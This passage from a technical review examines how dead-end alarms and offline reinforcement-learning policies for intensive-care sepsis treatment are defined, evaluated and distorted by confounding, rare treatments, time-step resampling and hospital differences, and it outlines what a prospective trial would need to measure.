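In both dead ends and infeasible states, it is too late to avoid something bad, but the learner needs different signals to identify them. For dead ends, it needs only the final outcome, which hospitals record anyway. For feasible sets, someone must decide what counts as a violation at every step, but the resulting signal is close to the decision that caused the trouble. Dead ends are also permanent, whereas a robot that can't avoid touching a hazard may leave it a second later and be in a feasible state again.

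The larger difference is that failure is certain from a dead end, while a state is strictly infeasible if every policy has at least some chance of failure from it. In a deterministic environment, the two definitions are equivalent if failure itself is the violation. In a random environment, most states can be strictly infeasible without being dead ends. The table applies each definition to the five-state example, with failure as the only violation.

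| Definition | Condition | S | H | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead end | Failure is certain under every policy | no | no | yes |
| Infeasible, strict test | No policy rules out failure | yes | yes | yes |
| Infeasible, as FISOR estimates it | Lowest possible risk of failure is above 3.8 per cent | yes | yes | yes |

The strict test is useless here because even the best plan fails 5 per cent of the time, which makes every state infeasible. All three actions at H also have the same worst case, so the test gives no basis for choosing a1 over a3. In intensive care, where any patient might die, nearly every state would fail the test.

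FISOR and FOCAL escape this problem, apparently by accident. They fit $Q_h$ to sampled next states by squared error, which averages over outcomes instead of taking the worst. Let p be the lowest achievable probability of a violation after some action in a state that is safe now. With γ close to 1 and exact estimates,

$$Q_h=25p-(1-p)=26p-1$$

The action therefore counts as feasible if p is at most 1/26, or about 3.8 per cent. When failure is the only violation, p also equals $-Q_D^*$, so the hazard value is DeD's failure value on another scale, with a built-in feasibility threshold. At H, the hazards are 0.3 for a1, 9.4 for a2 and 25 for a3. FISOR would class S and H as infeasible and minimise the hazard in both, which gives the best plan, "through" followed by a1.

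The threshold depends on the number used to mark a violation. Zheng and colleagues chose 25 because FISOR performed best when the average predicted hazard was near zero, a reason unrelated to how much risk is acceptable. Replacing 25 with 99 would lower the tolerated risk to 1 per cent. Anyone using FISOR in a random environment would have to choose this number deliberately.

*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) studies policies that learn online in deterministic problems, and defines a policy's feasible set as the states from which it avoids violations with probability 1. The paper's graded risk measure generalises an earlier one, the expected value of $\gamma^N$, where N is the number of steps until the first violation. The earlier measure is 0 if no violation ever occurs and close to 1 if one is imminent. In a random environment,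 it approaches the probability of ever violating the constraint as γ approaches 1, so it could rank a1, a2 and a3 correctly where the strict test can't.

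## Testing alarms and policies without trying them

Researchers can run a robot's policy in a simulator and count the crashes. For a treatment policy, they usually have only old records and must estimate how patients would have fared under decisions their doctors didn't make. Estimating one policy's results from records of another policy's decisions is called *off-policy evaluation*. It is as hard as learning a policy from those records, because both require knowing what follows actions that the records rarely or never show.

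Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) described these problems early, in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*. They advise readers of any such study to ask whether the algorithm had all the information that influenced the doctors, how many patients the evaluation actually depends on, and whether the policy would behave as intended with new patients.

### Counting the patients who happened to match

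*Importance sampling* relies on patients whose doctors happened to do what the new policy recommends. Patient n, with return $G_n$, gets a weight $w_n$, and the estimated value of the policy π is the weighted average over all N patients:

$$w_n=\prod_t\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)},\qquad \hat V=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N w_n\,G_n$$

In the five-state example, suppose doctors sent half of 1,000 patients "through" and gave a1 to 70 per cent of those. Then 350 patients followed the plan "through, then a1", and each gets a weight of 1/(0.5 × 0.7), or about 2.86. On average 17.5 of them fail, so the estimated failure rate is 17.5 × 2.86/1,000, which is the correct 5 per cent.

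Long episodes leave far fewer matches. Suppose a policy recommends one treatment at every step, and doctors give that treatment 80 per cent of the time:

| Decisions per patient | Patients who match throughout, out of 3,855 | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,084 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1,263 | 3.1 |
| 13 | 212 | 18 |
| 18 | 69 | 56 |
| 42 | 0.3 | about 12,000 |

The problem can be worse with real records. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) tested a learned sepsis policy on the records of 3,855 patients, with one decision every four hours. On average, only 25 patients had a weight above zero, and their stays averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment matched only 167 patients.

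The patients whose treatment matches a policy can also be unusual. One version of importance sampling ranked a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors above all the others, because the only patients who matched it were those who had needed neither.

Patients with very different weights don't contribute equally, so researchers report an *effective sample size*:

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\bigl(\sum_n w_n\bigr)^2}{\sum_n w_n^2}$$

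Four patients with equal weights count as four. If their weights are 1, 1, 1 and 97, they count as 1.06.

Short time steps make this problem worse. Sun and Tang compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same 18,377 intensive-care stays. For the more stable of their two types of policy, the effective sample size was 306 to 341 with eight-hour steps, 144 to 163 with four-hour steps and 26 to 50 with one-hour steps. Mortality was 5.9 per cent, so an effective sample of 50 patients would include about three deaths. With one-hour steps, the policy with the highest estimated survival (97.6 per cent, against 94.1 for the clinicians) also had the smallest effective sample size.

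Researchers can test an alarm that only predicts death by comparing its flags with the outcomes of all patients. A claim that avoiding flagged treatments would save lives is harder to test, though still easier than a complete treatment policy. Suppose the new policy copies the doctors except that it never gives a flagged treatment, and doctors give one at 1 per cent of steps. About 88 per cent of patients with 13 steps would have received no flagged treatment, so their records would still match the new policy. The importance weights, which correct for differences between the new policy and the doctors' choices, become large only in states where doctors nearly always choose a flagged treatment.

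### Fitted Q-evaluation

*Fitted Q-evaluation* needs no matching patients. It trains a Q-function for the policy under test, using recorded transitions and the target

$$r+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,Q(s',a')$$

The evaluation uses the sum where Q-learning uses a maximum, so it doesn't select overestimated actions itself. But the policy may already favor them. If a learner chose the unlogged action a3 at H because its estimated value was wrong, the evaluation also has to estimate a value for a3. A second network with the same error would then give a failure rate of zero for a policy that always fails.

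Importance sampling gives every patient a weight of zero for this policy, so the estimated value is 0. This means that nobody fails if failure counts as −1, but that nobody succeeds if success counts as 1. The contradiction at least shows that there is no evidence about the policy, whereas fitted Q-evaluation produces a plausible number even without such evidence.

### No record labels a dead end

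A dead-end alarm has a further problem. Survival rules out a dead end but death doesn't confirm one, so nobody can count an alarm's correct flags. Suppose an alarm gives these results:

| | Died | Survived |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 40 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 860 |

The detection rate, the false-alarm rate and the AUC measure how well an alarm predicts death under the care patients actually received. If nothing could have saved the 60 flagged patients who died, 60 per cent of the flags were correct, but if a drug that nobody tried would have saved them all, every flag was wrong. The record is the same in both cases, so all three measures are too.

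The record does set an upper limit on how many flagged patients were in dead ends, since that number can't exceed the number who died. When Killian and colleagues ran DeD on newer data, 37 per cent of the patients it flagged died, so at least 63 per cent were not in a dead end when flagged. This is not an objection if the flags mean "high risk" rather than "no hope".

Another check is possible for the values themselves. $-Q_D^*$ is the lowest achievable risk of death, so real doctors can't do better on average unless they use information that the state leaves out. If a network gives a group of patients a lowest achievable risk of 50 per cent and only 30 per cent die, the network is too pessimistic. If 70 per cent die, the estimate may be right, or it may be too optimistic. (DeD would first have to correct for its oversampling of deaths.)

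### Sicker patients get stronger treatment

Doctors give stronger treatment to patients who are more likely to die anyway. This is *confounding by severity*, and it can make a helpful drug look harmful. In the following invented case, the drug lowers mortality in both groups:

| | Given the drug | Died | Not given it | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 800 | 320 (40%) | 200 | 100 (50%) |
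| Less ill | 200 | 10 (5%) | 800 | 80 (10%) |
| All | 1,000 | 330 (33%) | 1,000 | 180 (18%) |

If the state doesn't distinguish the two groups, the learner assigns a failure value of −0.33 to giving the drug and −0.18 to withholding it. DeD's thresholds then put a red flag on giving the drug and only a yellow one on withholding it. More patients with the same pattern would only make these wrong values more precise.

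Including severity in the state fixes this example. In practice, the state would have to include everything that influenced both treatment and survival, which no statistical test can confirm. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review, calls the assumption that nothing is missing "rarely true", partly because records omit a clinician's overall impression of the patient. An alarm can still predict death well when this assumption fails, but it may flag the wrong treatments.

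Some studies plot mortality against the difference between the dose given and the dose a policy recommends. They count it as support for the policy if mortality is lowest where the difference is zero. Gottesman and colleagues obtained a similar curve for a random policy and for one that never treats anyone. Sicker patients receive larger doses, and most recommended doses are small on the scale of the plot, so the curve mainly shows that patients on high doses die more often.

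Statistical significance doesn't make these estimates reliable either. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) covers five families of offline algorithms and 14 reward designs, using data from 44,894 stroke patients. Fitted Q-evaluation estimated a small improvement over the doctors (0.0069, p = 0.048). When the researchers added a penalty for early neurological deterioration, the estimate rose to 0.0101 and looked much more certain (p = 0.0002). But the rewards partly measured how ill patients had been at the start. In one of three further analyses, the estimated benefit shrank by 75 to 90 per cent, and none of the three supported a clinically meaningful improvement. Death, the outcome that DeD learns from, also depends on how ill patients were at the start.

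### When care stops

Withdrawing treatment can make a prediction of death come true. Suppose 40 per cent of patients in a given state would recover with full treatment, but doctors expect them all to die and withdraw care from 90 per cent of them. If nobody survives withdrawal, observed mortality is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 96 per cent. DeD and DistDeD have no action for withdrawing life support, so their estimates count these deaths as deaths from the illness. Researchers could leave out patients with a recorded decision to limit care and see whether the flags change. The result would be biased because the remaining patients are less ill, but a large change would be a warning that the flags may depend on these decisions.

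Once an alarm is in use, it can cause the same error. Suppose 60 of 100 flagged patients would die under ordinary care. If the flag leads staff to give up on 20 who would have lived, 80 die and the alarm looks more accurate, whereas if staff respond by saving 20 who would have died, 40 die and it looks less accurate. Accuracy measured after introduction can therefore be higher for a harmful alarm than for a useful one. Retraining on those records would build the error into the next version.

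### Rare treatments

Rarity can distort a treatment's estimated value in either direction. Gottesman and colleagues report that learned sepsis policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the most severely ill patients, because nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died. Minimal treatment had almost never been tried on them, so there were no bad results to count against it. A conservative penalty that is too strong has the opposite effect, causing harmless but rare treatments to be flagged.

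The outcomes usually can't show which error has occurred. If two of five patients died after a treatment, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its risk runs from 5 to 85 per cent. A more useful test would be to take a common treatment with good results, delete most of its uses from the training data and retrain. If the retrained model then flags the treatment, its rarity must be the cause. This tests only the algorithm, but it needs no dead-end labels or new patients.

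### Time steps and the order of events

*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* measures how much fixed time steps distort real records. The researchers studied 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin infusions and looked for high or low glucose readings that led staff to change the dose. In more than 70 per cent of cases, the reading and the change fell into the same step. If a program pairs each dose with the previous step's measurements, as is now recommended, the reading appears to come after the dose it prompted. The median delay between a high reading and an increase in insulin was 14 minutes. A gap that long falls within a single one-hour step about 77 per cent of the time and within a four-hour step about 94 per cent, so hourly data don't remove the problem.

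The team then ran a trial with 30 virtual diabetes patients, reserving six for the final test. The simulated clinician adjusted insulin at random intervals of ten minutes to two hours. The team trained behaviour cloning, CQL and IQL on the original data and on versions with fixed time steps. With four-hour steps, all three did worse than the policy that had produced the data, and up to 60 per cent worse than the same algorithms trained on the original timing.

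Fitted Q-evaluation did not detect this failure. It was reasonably accurate on the original data, but on data with two-hour or four-hour steps it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the agents achieved. The test was severe because decisions were at most two hours apart, so every four-hour step merged at least two of them. The timing was also random, while real doctors act sooner when a patient gets worse.

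The same reversal could affect alarms, whether their steps last four hours, as in DeD, or one hour, as in DistDeD. If a patient's blood pressure falls and a doctor starts a vasopressor within the same step, the fall may appear to follow the drug, and the alarm may flag the drug for a problem it was treating. Pairing the dose with measurements from the same step avoids this, but averaging those measurements may hide the fall. The simulated trial tested policies, not alarms, so how much the flags would change is unknown.

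An alarm that averages measurements over a step also cannot update until the step ends. With four-hour steps, a sudden deterioration may not affect the alarm for almost four hours. This delay is serious because DeD's values began to fall only four to eight hours before the first flag.

### Simulated patients and exact models

A simulator can supply the missing label. Researchers can return a simulated patient to the flagged state and try every treatment many times, which they can't do with a real patient. But it is hard to make the simulator realistic.

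In *MedGym*, Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) built a patient simulator from MIMIC-III sepsis records. It combines simple equations for the body with neural networks and lets a policy act at any time instead of at fixed steps. They fitted 770 models, each to one patient, and tested policies on 70 of them. Lower scores on SOFA, which measures organ failure, are better, and "safe time" is the share of time with blood lactate below 4 mmol/L.

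| Policy trained for | Timing | Average SOFA | Safe time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | fixed | 7.96 | 89.2% |
| All patients | adaptive | 7.45 | 89.4% |
| The individual patient | fixed | 6.41 | 97.5% |
| The individual patient | adaptive | 6.20 | 96.0% |

Policies trained for one patient did clearly better than general ones, while adaptive timing improved SOFA slightly and had no consistent effect on lactate. Each policy was trained only once, so the small differences may be due to chance. The gap between individual and general policies suggests that alarms may also miss differences between patients, since DeD and DistDeD assign the same risk to any two patients with the same state. But each individual model learned from the patient's whole stay, and that record isn't available during treatment. A model that reproduces one patient's recorded course may also be wrong about treatments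 the patient never received. MedGym scores organ function and lactate rather than death, so it would need a failure state to test a dead-end alarm.

If a model is small enough, a computer can calculate the risks exactly. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) does this for a public model with 717 states, built from about 17,000 sepsis patients. The best possible policy gives a survival rate of 87.5 per cent and the worst 63.3 per cent. Running the same calculation from each state would give the lowest achievable risk of death from that state, and so identify every dead end in the model. Researchers could then train DeD on simulated records and compare the states it flags with the true dead ends.

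Such a check would be exact only for the model. Each state is a cluster of patients, and the transition probabilities come from confounded data on treatment in 2001–2012. The 87.5 per cent figure may also be too high, because finding the best policy means maximizing over estimated probabilities.

Gross also trained a neural network to copy the best policy, then let it explore other equally good actions. It reached 87.5 per cent survival, the highest possible in the model. In 93.4 per cent of states, its most important input was the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours. The network may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition, a strategy that could fail outside the model. DeD's state also includes the previous treatment, so it would be worth testing how many flags change when this input is removed.

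### Moving to another hospital

Gottesman and colleagues warned in 2019 that a policy may fail at another hospital, or at the same one a year later if standards of treatment change. Learned sepsis policies can also vary when the patient data stay the same. In the researchers' 2018 experiments, dividing the same patients into 100 clusters from different random starting points produced policies that agreed with the first on only 26 per cent of treatment choices.

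OVISS (Kalimouttou and colleagues, 2025) used data from several hospitals to study when to start vasopressin, a vasopressor, in septic shock. According to the literature review in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, OVISS used hourly data from four sources, including MIMIC-IV, and was evaluated only retrospectively. Data from several hospitals can show whether a policy depends on one hospital's habits, but they can't remove confounding that the hospitals share, such as doctors' tendency to give stronger treatment to sicker patients.

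DeD's and DistDeD's medical results all come from one Boston hospital. Doctors at another hospital might use different doses, measure lactate less often or withdraw care later, and any of these could change the estimates. A flagged patient's chance of dying also depends on the overall death rate. With α = 1, 36 per cent of the patients DistDeD flagged died. If its detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same but mortality were 5.9 per cent, as in Sun and Tang's data, about 18 per cent of flagged patients would die.

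### What a prospective test would have to measure

Nobody appears to have tested a dead-end alarm prospectively. Of the 50 studies from 2016 to 2026 in the same review, 45, including the DeD study, used only retrospective evaluation, and two used simulators. The other three ran human trials, which concerned type 2 diabetes, brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, and incontinence after prostate surgery.

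A sensible first stage would be a silent trial, in which the alarm runs on live data but staff don't see it. This would show how often measurements arrive late, how many flags a ward gets each day and how many survivors get at least one. The trial should also record whether each flag comes before staff have recognised the danger, for example by calling a senior doctor or discussing limits on care, because a flag is of little use if they already know. Researchers should also calculate an ordinary mortality score for the same patients, for comparison.

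To find out whether the alarm helps, researchers would have to randomly assign wards or patients to visible or hidden flags and compare deaths among flagged patients in the two groups. They would also need to count changes in treatment, harm from those changes, and decisions to withdraw care. If they measured only accuracy, the alarm could look successful because clinicians gave up on flagged patients, who then died.

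A trial of visible flags could disprove, but not prove, the claim that flagged patients are in dead ends. If visible flags reduced deaths after the first flag, some flagged patients must have been savable. If they made no difference, the patients may have been beyond help, or staff may have ignored the flags or responded with the wrong treatment.

The trial would also have to be large. If 36 per cent of flagged patients die under ordinary care, detecting a fall to 30 per cent takes about 960 flagged patients in each group (for 80 per cent power at the usual 5 per cent significance level). DistDeD at α = 1 flags about 22 per cent of patients, so the trial would need nearly 9,000 people with sepsis, more than the 6,188 whose records Killian and colleagues used to develop and test it.
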